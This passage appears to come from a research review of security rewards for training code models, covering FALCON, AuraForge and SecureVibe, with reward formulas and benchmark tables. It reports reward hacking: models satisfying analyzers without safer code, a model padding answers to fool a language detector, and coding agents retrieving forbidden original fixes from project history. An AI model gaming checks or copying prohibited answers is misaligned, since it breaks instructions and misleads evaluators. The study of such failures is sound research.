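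A probe can also create the violation it reports. For example, a script meant to attack a file-reading function might open a secret file itself and print the contents, which would look like a leak. FALCON rejects probes that replace the function under attack or perform the suspicious operation themselves. After a probe runs, the record must also show that the function under attack caused the event. On SusVibes tasks, these checks rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes, mostly after the probes had run.

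One of the fixed rules flags crashes caused by memory errors. Another 21 rules, which cover 33 CWE entries, each look for the visible consequence of a weakness, such as a program reading a file outside its permitted folder. The team wrote these rules from the CWE entries and reports that it did not adjust them to benchmark results. FALCON uses only the rules in training, but when it helps a model repair code, a language model judges any record the rules can't settle.

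### Full marks without evidence

The reward has the same form as REAL's, with equal weights:

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{func}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{sec}}, \qquad r_{\text{sec}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a rule flags a violation} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A program gets the full security score under "otherwise" if it withstood an attack, but also if the rules can't decide or if FALCON rejected every probe and has no evidence.

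The team chose this rule because a false alarm would repeatedly penalize the same correct code, pushing the model toward over-defensive programs that work less well. Under this rule, the model loses points only for something that happened when the program ran. If missing evidence were also penalized, the model would lose reward whenever a probe didn't fit its code, and it might learn to write code that suits the probes.

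The cost is that undetected flaws earn full marks. Suppose the probes catch a share c of vulnerable programs and wrongly flag a share f of secure ones. A secure program that fails a share d of its functional tests then earns more on average than a vulnerable program that passes them all only if

$$d < c - f$$

The right-hand side is J, the difference in acceptance rates used earlier. If the probes catch 40% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flag 2% of secure ones, the reward favors the secure program as long as it fails fewer than 38% of its tests. If they catch only 15%, the limit falls to 13%.

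The paper compares attackers on programs that GPT-5.4 wrote for CWEval. When asked for 5 to 10 probes per target, GPT-5.4 exposed a violation in 36.1% of tasks, and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 16.8%. Asking for 10 to 20 probes raised GPT-5.4's figure to 40.3% but left the smaller model's unchanged. If most of GPT-5.4's findings are real, the smaller model misses more than half of the flaws. The attacker in training was Qwen3-8B, also a small model, and the paper doesn't report how many flaws its probes caught there.

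Naming the weakness in advance, as SecCoderX does for its detector, didn't help the attacker. When asked for 2 to 5 probes, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 26.1% of tasks with the correct name and 26.9% without it. A wrong name lowered its success to 16.8%.

To save computation, the team had Qwen3-8B write the probes only once, after reading the untrained code model's solutions, and reused them throughout training. A code model could therefore learn to block just those inputs. It could also avoid a probe by accident if the probe attacks a helper function that its new solution doesn't have. The probe then produces no evidence, and the program gets full marks.

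FALCON also inherits the tie in REAL's weighted sum between useless programs and vulnerable ones that pass every test.

### Six security rewards on the same tasks

The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 655 training tasks of SecCodePLT+, the larger of REAL's two datasets. All runs used GRPO with the same functional reward and settings, and differed only in the security reward. The team trained each version with three random seeds. Runs with two security rewards used their average as the security score.

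Scores are for the dataset's 164 test tasks. Func-Sec@1 is the share of single attempts that pass both the functional and the security tests.

| Security reward | Func-Sec@1, 3 billion | Func-Sec@1, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyzer | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL's analyzer and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL's analyzer | 57.3% | 70.9% |
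| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

FALCON beats REAL's analyzer by the equivalent of 19 of the 164 tasks for the larger model and 17 for the smaller one. Some other differences in the table are much smaller. For example, adding REAL's analyzer to FALCON improved the larger model's result by fewer than four tasks.

Every model's own training reward rose steadily. For the smaller model, reward kept rising in the run with only REAL's analyzer and the run with only SecCodePRM, even as their Func-Sec@1 began to fall. This is consistent with reward overoptimization.

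This evidence isn't conclusive, because the rewards were measured on the training tasks and the test scores on different ones. The model made 400 attempts at each training task (eight in each of 50 passes through the data), so it may have learned solutions that don't carry over to new tasks. FALCON's runs used the same tasks for just as long and held up better, so this kind of overfitting can't explain the whole difference. A clearer test would apply REAL's analyzer and SecCodePRM to the programs written for the test tasks. If the scores from these tools rose while Func-Sec@1 fell, the models would be learning to satisfy the checks without writing better code.

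Func-Sec@1 also combines two kinds of failure. When it falls, the programs may have become less secure, or they may have stopped working.

The item lookup suggests why adding FALCON helps. Suppose REAL's analyzer and SecCodePRM both accept the lookup that removes semicolons. Its average security score is then perfect, so it gets the same reward as the version with bound parameters. If FALCON replaces either check and flags the lookup, the average security score drops to 0.5 and the total reward to 0.75. The remaining check also helps when no probe exposes a flaw. FALCON then gives every attempt the same score, which GRPO cancels out, so the other check determines which attempts score higher.

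The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the results don't show which check to pair with FALCON. FALCON worked better with REAL's analyzer on the smaller model and with SecCodePRM on the larger one, even though SecCodePRM alone scored lowest at both sizes.

Models trained with FALCON also stayed closer to the original model, possibly because they had less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward. Or FALCON may give many attempts the same security score, which would make the updates smaller.

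### The missing run without a security reward

All six versions included a security reward, so the experiment ranks security rewards but can't show how much any of them adds to a reward for passing tests.

REAL's own experiments, which used the same tasks, fill part of this gap. There, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved only 29.9% of the test tasks, so it wrote correct and secure code for at most that share. If the two setups are comparable, even SecCodePRM's 54.5% is a large improvement. But training on functional tests alone raised the share of solved tasks to 78.0%, and Yao and colleagues don't report how many of those programs would pass the security tests. If 70% of them did, a purely functional reward would have matched SecCodePRM. REAL's detector accepted only 37% of those programs, but it sometimes flags secure code.

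The experiment also covers only two small models from one family and one set of tasks. The team compared its own method with other people's, and the final tests may have favored FALCON because they resemble its probes more than an analyzer: the tests and the probes both run the program on hostile input. Running an attack is also closer to what developers care about, though, and FALCON's evaluation, unlike REAL's, did not reuse a training reward as the judge.

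### Repairing code with different feedback

The same gap between reported and real progress appeared in another experiment, which involved no training. GPT-5.4-mini wrote solutions to CWEval's 119 tasks and revised them over five rounds. The team compared four sources of feedback and tracked the share of programs that each one rated secure. They measured actual progress with CWEval's own tests, which none of the sources used.

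| Source of feedback | Change in its own secure rate | Change in Func-Sec@1 |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model reading the source code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Model-written tests with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

According to the model reading the source code, 19 more programs were secure by the last round, but the number that passed CWEval's tests for both correctness and security had not changed. The model's feedback did affect the results within each language, with six more programs passing in Python, four fewer in C++ and two fewer in Go.

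The tests with expected results show why FALCON separates attacks from verdicts. If the attacking model gives the wrong expected output, the feedback encourages the coding model to change correct code. With this feedback, Func-Sec@1 fell from 72% to 64% in Python and from 47% to 32% in Go. The total loss was only two tasks, so this is stronger evidence that the feedback didn't help than that it did harm.

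FALCON also used GPT-5.4-mini as the attacker and judge, so its gains did not come from a stronger model. But it may have used much more computation than the other methods, since it writes several probes for each function. The paper doesn't compare it with giving the coding model more attempts and choosing the best one.

Gains were much smaller in large projects. On SusVibes, FALCON attacked the functions that the agent had changed and allowed up to five rounds of repairs. Across three harnesses, average SecPass rose by 3.2 to 5.0 points for each of the four models tested, while Func-Sec@1 on CWEval rose by about 25 points. For GPT-5.4, SecPass rose from 20.3% to 25.3% and FuncPass from 68.8% to 71.0%. About 64% of its working solutions were still insecure, so FALCON either missed the flaws or failed to get them fixed. A training reward based on such attacks could also miss many flaws in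 large projects.

### Error rates

The team also measured how often different checks gave the right verdict on CWEval. J is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Check | What it examined | Insecure cases caught | Secure cases accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | Source code | 33.6% | 82.1% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5-mini | Source code | 70.1% | 49.0% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.2 | Source code | 72.0% | 49.6% | 0.22 |
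| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Source code | 73.1% | 62.7% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | Record of the attack | 99.8% | 76.1% | 0.76 |
| FALCON's fixed rules | Record of the attack | 97.4% | 97.7% | 0.95 |

CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the insecure cases. GPT-5.2 flagged 72.0% of the insecure cases when it read source code, but also 50.4% of the secure ones. Its J, the difference between those two rates, is about 0.22, only slightly higher than CodeQL's.

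GPT-5.2 did much better when it judged the record of an attack, because it no longer had to predict what the program would do. It still flagged 24% of secure cases, which is often enough to justify keeping language-model judges out of the training reward.

The comparison favors the checks that used records. For this test, the team ran CWEval's own attacks, for which it knew the correct verdicts. The fixed rules therefore only had to recognize whether an attack had worked, while CodeQL and the models reading source code had to find the flaw themselves. FALCON's accuracy of about 97.5% doesn't account for flaws that its attacker never finds, so J for the complete method must be lower when the attacker misses many.

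### Fewer warnings without more secure programs

In *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), an analyzer reward also showed little benefit on independent tests. The comparison did not include FALCON. It used GRPO to train two Gemma 4 models, rewarding code that passed tests without warnings from Pylint, Bandit or Safety, which check code or its dependencies.

As a baseline, the untrained model wrote four programs per task. A selection rule dropped any that failed the examples in the prompt, then chose the one with the fewest serious warnings from the rest. The trained model used the same procedure, so the table shows the effect of training alone.

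| Measure | Gemma 4 31B, untrained | Trained | Gemma 4 26B, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a security warning | 35.6% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| CWEval, correct and secure | 55.4% | 56.2% | 50.4% | 53.2% |
| BaxBench, correct and secure | 40.1% | 38.2% | 37.1% | 38.5% |

Training clearly reduced the warnings, but the changes on CWEval and BaxBench were within the margin of error. That margin was 7 to 8 points on CWEval, so the training could have had a moderate benefit that the test didn't detect. The result applies only to these general-purpose tools, not to REAL's specialized detector.

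On BaxBench, choosing the best of several attempts raised the untrained models' scores by about 7 points over a single attempt. Without this baseline, much of the improvement from selection could be mistaken for a benefit of training.

However, the 31-billion-parameter model's CWEval score fell beyond four attempts, even as the selected programs had fewer maintainability warnings. Selecting among attempts can therefore overoptimize an imperfect check without changing the model.

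Kadam also compared 29 published security techniques on the same model. Of these, 23 produced fewer insecure-code detections on CyberSecEval than the best-of-several baseline, but only 6 produced a higher share of programs that were both correct and secure on CWEval. Some of these differences are too small to be reliable, so the counts don't show whether any particular technique works, but they do show that having fewer detections is a poor substitute for passing security tests.

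### When the wording changes

All of FALCON's training runs used requests in the style of one dataset, so a model might learn to write secure code only when a request looks like those in training. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, from January 2026, tested for this problem in three earlier methods, none of which uses reinforcement learning. SVEN adds a learned signal to the prompt, SafeCoder fine-tunes the model, and PromSec repeatedly repairs the code and rewrites the prompt until an analyzer finds no weakness.

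GPT-4o altered the prompts mainly by reversing security advice, for example changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", or by rewriting comments as a beginner's questions. The table compares CodeQL's results with those of tests that check function and security together.

| Method | Check | Original prompt | Advice reversed | Beginner's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | CodeQL | 66.3% | 61.0% | 49.6% |
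| SVEN | Tests | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | CodeQL | 64.8% | 71.8% | 37.3% |
| SafeCoder | Tests | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | CodeQL | 98.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| PromSec | Tests | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

With PromSec, the altered prompts cut the share of correct and secure programs by more than half, while its CodeQL score rose slightly. The share of PromSec's programs that didn't work rose from 60.0% to 70.8% with reversed advice and to 76.0% with beginner's questions. SafeCoder's CodeQL score in the last column is low mostly because it produced code for only 45.7% of those prompts.

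PromSec's original evaluation used Bandit for Python, so CodeQL served here as a second check. CodeQL's results were even more favorable than those of Bandit, which passed 80.7% of the programs written from the original prompts. Agreement between analyzers is therefore weak evidence that code is secure.

The test scores are low partly because the models are old. The 2.7-billion-parameter SVEN model solves only 11.7% of HumanEval's ordinary coding tasks on its first attempt. According to the paper, 3% to 17% of programs passed every check under the altered prompts, which can't be right, because only 1.3% to 4.8% passed the tests alone. This mistake doesn't affect the test results in the table.

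A similar experiment with FALCON's models would show whether their secure habits survive a change of wording.

### Attackers that keep learning

FALCON's probes stay the same even when the code model learns to block them. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead trained attackers and defenders together, although their defenders review code rather than write it.

The attacker edits a real web application to complete a development task while hiding a known type of weakness. Its reward is

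$$R_{\text{attacker}} = F\,(1-q)$$

F is 1 only if the edited application builds, passes its tests, completes the task and can be attacked with a working exploit. Otherwise, F is 0 and the attacker gets no reward. When the defenders review individual changes, q is their average confidence in the correct verdict. If F is 1, the attacker's reward rises as q falls, from 0.1 when q is 0.9 to 0.7 when q is 0.3. In some rounds, the attacker must instead write a harmless change that the defenders will mistake for a vulnerable one, and F is then 1 only if no exploit works.

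The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable changes a reviewer catches and the share of harmless changes it accepts. Guessing scores 50%. On four applications not used in training, a 7-billion-parameter reviewer scored 55.9% before security training and 59.3% after supervised fine-tuning. Further training against a frozen attacker raised the score to 60.8%, and training against attackers that kept learning raised it to 64.8%.

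This suggests that FALCON might also benefit from new probes during training, which its team leaves for future work. The evidence is indirect because reviewing code and writing it are different tasks. Pahwa and colleagues also warn that a defender's training reward can keep rising after the attacker stops improving, so they measured progress against earlier attackers and an outside one. A code model that learned to block a fixed set of probes could give the same false impression of progress.

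The trained reviewer would itself be a weak reward for unfamiliar projects, where its balanced accuracy was 64.8% (a J of 0.30). On new tasks in the application used for training, it scored 87.0% (a J of 0.74). A working exploit gives more direct evidence. In a comparison on 600 changes, a static check flagged 18.3% of those that no exploit could trigger and missed 4.6% of those that an exploit did trigger.

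But each exploit script in this system confirms only one type of weakness, so someone has to write a new script before the attackers and defenders can train on another type.

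## AuraForge: writing attack tests from past security fixes

Writing security tests by hand takes expert time, so the easiest source is a project that has already fixed a vulnerability and added a test for it. Zhao and colleagues got the tests for SusVibes this way. The fixes they collected included about 2,000 from Python projects, but only 186 became tasks. That is enough for a benchmark but not much for training. SWE-smith, which is used to train agents on ordinary bugs, has about 50,000 tasks.

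AuraForge, a method by Wang and colleagues, has language models write the missing tests. It produced AuraGym, a collection of 679 tasks from 344 projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, covering 177 CWE entries. A matching collection that uses only maintainers' tests has 431 tasks. The extra tasks are all in Python, where generated tests raised the number of tasks from 202 to 476. For JavaScript and TypeScript, the team considered only fixes that already came with test files, so generated tests could improve the checks but not add tasks.

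### Tests that check for one fix

Maintainers add a security test to make sure that nobody undoes their fix. Such a test may therefore check for the fix itself, not for the attack. Here are two tests for the item lookup:

```python
# Checks the wording of the query
assert "WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?" in last_query

# Checks the effect of the attack
rows = find_items(cur, "wiley", "name' OR 'a'='a")
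assert all(row["owner"] == "wiley" for row in rows)
```

Both reject the joined lookup and accept the one with bound parameters. But the first also rejects a secure lookup that names its parameters or reverses the order of the two conditions.

*Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) found tests this strict in 21 of the 200 tasks in an early version of SusVibes. In one task, from the template library Jinja, the code had to refuse a malicious attribute name with the message "Spaces are not allowed". An agent's code refused the name but failed the test because it gave a different message.

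Other tests search the source code for certain text instead of running the attack. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, started from an existing collection of vulnerabilities and found that many of its tests worked this way, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comments. Security experts rewrote the tests with an agent's help, then tried them on vulnerable code with the lines of the real fix pasted in as comments. They kept a security suite only if it still rejected that code.

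### From a fix to an attack test

One of AuraForge's tasks comes from NocoBase, a tool for building applications without programming. NocoBase can load a record together with all its ancestors. The original code did this by pasting the records' keys into an SQL query. Users could choose some of these keys, so an attacker could set one to a value containing SQL that made the query return data from another table, such as password hashes. The maintainers fixed this with bound parameters.

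AuraForge turns such a fix into a task as follows:

1. As with SusVibes, it removes the feature from the vulnerable version of the project and writes a request that does not mention the flaw. Here the request asks for code that loads a record's parents.
2. An agent reads public reports of the vulnerability, without access to the project's code, and states what must never happen. For NocoBase, no value from a record may change the structure of a query.
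3. The same agent lists ways to attack, each with an entry point and a visible sign of success. It also lists harmless differences between correct programs, such as output formatting, that the tests must ignore. It does not list defenses, because naming one could steer the tests toward it.
4. A second agent works inside the project and writes tests for every attack on the list. One NocoBase test stores a secret in another table, creates a record whose key contains an attack, requests that record's parents and checks that the secret does not come back.
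5. The pipeline runs the suite on the vulnerable and fixed versions. It keeps the suite only if both runs finish without execution errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one.

The second agent can apply the real fix to check whether its tests give the correct results, but its instructions forbid basing the tests on how the fix works. If it can't write a reliable suite, the pipeline drops the task.

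The last step is an advantage over FALCON, which has no known vulnerable and fixed versions to try its probes on. But that step uses just two programs, so a test that accepts only the exact wording of the maintainers' query would also pass. Showing that a suite accepts other secure solutions requires a larger set of programs.

### Comparing the tests on 2,450 solutions

Two models, Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, attempted the tasks that had both kinds of test. Wang and colleagues compared the two security suites on 2,450 solutions that passed the functional tests. In the table, a false positive is a secure solution a suite rejects, and recall is the share of vulnerable solutions it rejects.

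| Language | Secure solutions | False positives, human | False positives, generated | Vulnerable solutions | Recall, human | Recall, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 366 | 12.8% | 2.2% | 547 | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| TypeScript | 190 | 21.1% | 3.7% | 1,059 | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| JavaScript | 79 | 24.1% | 3.8% | 254 | 100% | 99.2% |
| All | 635 | 16.7% | 2.8% | 1,815 | 98.3% | 98.6% |

The difference in recall is too small to matter, but the difference in false positives is large and holds in all three languages. This drop in false positives raises J, the difference in acceptance rates, from 0.82 to 0.96.

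These rates depend on how the team decided which solutions were secure. The two suites agreed on 2,271 solutions, and the team took the shared verdict as correct. For each of the other 179, a language model wrote its own attack, confirmed that it worked on the historical vulnerable code and failed on the fixed code, then ran it against the solution. The model wasn't told which suite was which. The team checked 33 of the model's rulings by hand and overturned two.

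Treating agreement as correct makes both suites look better than they are, because a vulnerable solution that both accept counts as secure. If 50 of the 511 solutions that both accepted were vulnerable, recall would fall to about 96% for both. The ranking would hardly change, but neither 98% figure measures the share of all vulnerabilities that a suite catches.

### Why the suites were wrong

Of the human-written suites' 106 false positives, 68 came from tests that required some detail of the original fix. For example, the NocoBase maintainers' tests recorded the database query and required it to contain particular text. Of the four agent solutions that failed, three used a standard database library to build their queries, and the fourth used bound parameters in a query with slightly different wording. None of the four leaked the secret in the team's separate attack, and the generated suite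 accepted all of them.

Only 4 of the generated suites' 18 false positives were of this kind. Nine came from time or memory limits in three tasks about overloading a program, and even the maintainers' fix exceeded these limits on some runs.

Human-written suites missed 30 vulnerable solutions, 23 of them because the tests tried too few inputs or paths through the code. For example, Sentry, a service for monitoring software errors, lets people link a company login to an existing account. Sentry's test checked that someone who was not logged in could not link a login to another person's account. Four agent solutions blocked that attack but allowed it from anyone logged in to any account. The generated suite tried the attack while logged in as a different user and caught all four.

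A patch can block one attack without fixing the underlying vulnerability. In *P2Patch* (2026), an agent found another way to trigger the same vulnerability in 41 of 101 runs after a patch had blocked the original attack.

The generated test suites missed 25 vulnerable solutions. In 14 of these, the test could not have detected the flaw, often because it replaced the vulnerable step with a stand-in. More than half of the misses involved file paths or requests to other servers, where an attack can depend on exactly how the path or address is written. None involved injection or cross-site scripting.

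Maintainers' tests can catch problems that attack tests overlook. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a crash in PHP's `range()` function when it receives an unexpected mixture of types. Two patches stop the crash and pass the older tests, but one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a call that PHP is supposed to accept. Only the test the developers added with their fix catches this. AuraForge relies on the project's older functional tests for such cases, so a team that replaces the maintainers' security tests could lose some checks of ordinary behavior. Moving those checks into the functional suite might be worthwhile.

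The false positives probably explain little of agents' low scores on SusVibes. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, 25% of its working solutions passed the security tests. Correcting that figure for the error rates of human-written Python tests gives about 26%, because the tests wrongly reject nearly as many secure solutions as they accept vulnerable ones. This estimate is cautious, since Zhao and colleagues had revised many of the SusVibes tests. Scores were also low on the rewritten tests in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Six recent agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of its 450 tasks, but the best produced correct and secure code on only 25.1%.

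### False positives in a reward

A false positive does more harm in training than in a benchmark, where it only lowers a score. Suppose a model makes four working attempts at the NocoBase task, and GRPO gives a reward of 1 only to attempts that pass the security tests. The table compares a test that checks the query's wording with one that checks the attack's effect.

| Attempt | Secure? | Advantage, wording test | Advantage, attack test |
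|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes keys into the query | No | −0.58 | −1.73 |
| Lets a library build the query | Yes | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Bound parameters, different wording | Yes | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Bound parameters, maintainers' wording | Yes | +1.73 | +0.58 |

With the wording test, training discourages two secure attempts as much as the vulnerable one. If no attempt matches the maintainers' wording, all four get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the task. Similar failures could be common, since human-written suites rejected every secure solution on 33 of the 183 tasks that had at least one, while the generated suites did so on 4. Secure solutions are also scarce, at about a quarter of the working ones, so losing them does more harm to training.

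A model can also learn a strange habit from a consistent false positive. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another kept using English but added repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the language. A code model trained with tests based on old fixes might learn to imitate the wording of those fixes, which would raise its score without making its code safer.

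### When agents copy the fix

Even a perfect test can't show whether an agent worked out a defense or found the published one. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 SusVibes runs in which agents had access to the network and the project's history. The instructions prohibited retrieving the original implementation, but agents retrieved it in 16% of runs, and one model did in 40% of its runs. Most found it in the project's history, while others downloaded it or read a copy already installed on the machine.

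To find these cases, the team first used simple rules to flag runs with suspicious commands, about a quarter of the total. They then used a language model to check whether the agent in each flagged run had obtained the original code.

Copying distorts security scores more than functional ones. Removing the leaked history lowered scores by at most 8 points on two benchmarks of ordinary software tasks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models, and *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports drops of 3.3 to 6.9 points for three models. But Compagna found that Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-agent had copied the fix in 163 of 200 SusVibes tasks. The model's SecPass fell from 64% to 1.5% when the copied solutions were counted as failures.

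The 1.5% figure underestimates the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying. Compagna reports a SecPass of 8.4% for the same model in Claude Code, after the team had tightened its instructions against copying. Even so, copying greatly inflates the security score. Strong agents already write working code for most tasks, so copying has limited room to raise their functional scores. They rarely write secure code for these tasks, so copying the published version, which includes the security fix, can raise their security scores much more.

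A security reward would make this worse in training. If seven attempts contain the flaw and the eighth copies the fix, only the eighth earns the reward, and GRPO makes the model more likely to look up answers. Looking up answers doesn't help with a new feature, because there is no existing fix to find.

Wang and colleagues therefore removed the answers as well as prohibiting their use. Hiding only the commits containing the fix didn't work because agents found earlier or related versions elsewhere in the history, so the team deleted the whole history, along with built files and installed packages containing the feature. These copies remained because the team had prepared each environment with the fixed version, then rolled back only the visible source code.

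While an agent works, the environment blocks commands that would download code. A separate environment then grades the solution, and the security tests exist only there. The grader also discards any changes the agent made to files that the tests use.

Some tests are overly strict and require the exact error message from a published fix. An agent that passes one has probably seen the fix, so Compagna's team leaves these tests out of the scores but keeps them as a warning sign.

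### Training a 4-billion-parameter model

AuraForge's tests could serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, but Wang and colleagues leave that to future work. Instead, they had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempt the tasks, kept the solutions that passed both the functional and the security tests, and used them for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5 4B. The selection left 594 examples covering 300 of the 679 tasks.

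In 108 of these examples, DeepSeek had received a description of the weakness. The team removed this hint before training, so Qwen trained on ordinary requests followed by secure solutions. This lets a model learn from defenses that its teacher might not have written without the hint.

For comparison, the team trained another copy of Qwen on solutions selected with the human-written tests. The second benchmark is a new set of 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks from projects not used in training.

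| Training | SusVibes: FuncPass | SecPass | JavaScript and TypeScript: FuncPass | SecPass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Human-written tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| Generated tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |

Both kinds of training helped, but function improved much more than security. With the generated tests, working solutions on SusVibes rose from 24 to 52, and those that were also secure rose from 4 to 11. Working but insecure solutions therefore about doubled, from 20 to 41. The share of working solutions that were secure rose only from 17% to 21%, a change that chance could easily explain. That share rose more clearly on the new set, from none of 10 working solutions to 7 of 30.

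The results are weak evidence that generated tests are better for training. Across both benchmarks, the model trained with generated tests produced 18 secure solutions, against 14 for the other trained model. The generated tests also came with more tasks to learn from, which may explain the difference. The team could have checked this by using both kinds of test on the same tasks.

The experiment also lacks a model trained on solutions that passed only the functional tests. Imitating a much stronger model would probably improve a small one anyway, and some of the extra working solutions would be secure by chance. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show how much the security tests contributed. The paper also doesn't describe keeping the Python training projects separate from those in SusVibes, though it does describe such a separation for the other languages.

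False positives matter less in this kind of training than in reinforcement learning, because rejected solutions are left out of the training data, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the model away from them. In the comparison of 2,450 solutions, the human-written suites accepted 559, of which 5.4% were vulnerable, and the generated suites accepted 642, of which 3.9% were vulnerable. On those figures, the generated suites would give the model about 15% more examples to imitate, and a slightly smaller share of them would be vulnerable. The larger benefit would appear only when the tests are used as a reward, because better tests would then avoid discouraging secure code that differs from the original fix.

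Imitation may still be a necessary first step. At a SecPass of 2.1%, a group of eight attempts would include a correct and secure one at most 16% of the time, so in most groups GRPO would have no such attempt to reinforce. At 5.9%, the limit rises to 39%.

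## SecureVibe: rewarding agents for passing both kinds of test

The AuraForge team left reinforcement learning with its tests to future work. SecureVibe, a training recipe from September 2026, takes that step and rewards a coding agent for passing both functional and security tests. Its design came from the finding that when agents wrote working but insecure code, they were less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for the hidden risk as when their working code was secure.

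### What the agents did before submitting

SecureVibe used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for three behaviors in records of agents' work. Planning meant naming a task-specific risk and a way to address it. Coding meant adding a concrete protection, and testing meant writing or running a check for a security problem. The model had to quote evidence for each behavior. In a second step, without knowing whether the solution had passed, it judged whether each behavior addressed the same security property as the project's real fix.

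The table shows how strongly two of the behaviors correlated with passing the security tests in 166 working SusVibes solutions.

| Behavior | Aimed at any security risk | Aimed at the risk in the real fix |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a protection | −0.12 | +0.47 |
| Testing | −0.19 | +0.20 |

Planning for the right risk correlated with secure code (+0.29). Security work in general did not, and agents that ran more security tests of any kind did slightly worse. They may have been testing for the wrong thing.

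These correlations don't show that planning makes code secure. When a task has an obvious risk, such as a file path supplied by a user, an agent is more likely both to plan for it and to defend against it. When the risk is subtle, such as a password check whose timing reveals usernames, the agent may do neither. The largest correlation is also close to true by definition, since code that contains the right protection will usually pass a test for it. A better test is to change the agent's behavior and measure the effect. SusVibes did this by making an agent choose the likely risks before coding, which led to a small gain in security and a larger loss of working code.

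Separate evidence suggests that agents lack the habit of writing secure code more than the ability. In *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026), agents fixed 85.7% of their vulnerabilities once they saw the failing security tests. But on later tasks in a new session, they wrote the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never fixed one. Training the model's weights is one way to make such lessons carry over to new sessions.

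### Examples of planning and testing

The team trained Qwen 3.5 35B on two sets of tasks. AutoBaxBench has 560 tasks, each of which requires writing a web backend from scratch. PatchEval-Gen has 200 features removed from real projects the same way as in SusVibes, with security tests that came with the original fixes.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning. A larger model, MiniMax M2.7, attempted 240 of the tasks 20 times each, in four forms:

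1. Write the feature, with only a general reminder about security.
2. Write the feature, with the weakness to avoid named in the request.
3. Pick the weaknesses that apply to the feature from a list.
4. Write a security test for a named weakness.

The team kept correct picks from the list, programs that passed both kinds of test, and security tests that could distinguish the vulnerable version from the fixed one. It then trained Qwen to imitate these examples.

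### A reward in tiers

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the agent's submission gets one of five rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes the functional and security tests | 1 |
| Passes only the functional tests | 0.5 |
| Fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| The change can't be applied to the project | −0.75 |
| No valid submission | −1 |

Code that passes only the security tests gets −0.5, the same as code that fails both. This removes the tie in REAL's weighted sum, where a harmless program that did nothing earned as much as a working but vulnerable one. An item lookup that always returns an empty list now scores 1 point less than the joined lookup.

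The rule penalizes code that is slightly too careful. The lookup with bound parameters and an over-strict input check gets −0.5 because it fails one functional test, while the joined lookup gets 0.5.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task. One passes everything, four work but are vulnerable, and three fail the functional tests. The mean reward is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.556. The table gives the GRPO advantages under SecureVibe's reward and two stricter alternatives.

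| Outcome | Attempts | SecureVibe | Vulnerable code earns 0 | Only full success earns 1, all else 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 1 | +1.46 | +2.29 | +2.65 |
| Works but is vulnerable | 4 | +0.56 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| Fails functional tests | 3 | −1.24 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

Under SecureVibe's reward, training still makes the vulnerable attempts more likely. Each has a smaller advantage than the secure attempt, but there are four of them, so their advantages total 2.25, compared with 1.46 for the secure one.

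More generally, suppose a group has a full successes, b vulnerable working attempts and c functional failures. A vulnerable attempt gets a positive advantage if its reward of 0.5 is above the group's mean:

$$\frac{a + 0.5b - 0.5c}{a+b+c} < 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a < 2c$$

Training therefore discourages vulnerable working code only when full successes are more than twice as common as functional failures. Few agents reach that ratio on these tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests on SusVibes, GPT-5.6 Sol fully succeeded on 21.5% of tasks and failed the functional tests on 15.6%, so training on a group with that mix would still reinforce its vulnerable solutions.

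Lowering the reward for vulnerable code to 0 weakens the push toward it but, in the example, doesn't reverse it. Rewarding only full success does reverse it, but then a group with no full successes has no differences in reward, and the model learns nothing from it. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds that groups with one or two successes give a noisy signal, because the update depends on whichever attempts happened to succeed. *SecureCodeRL* used partial credit to avoid this problem.

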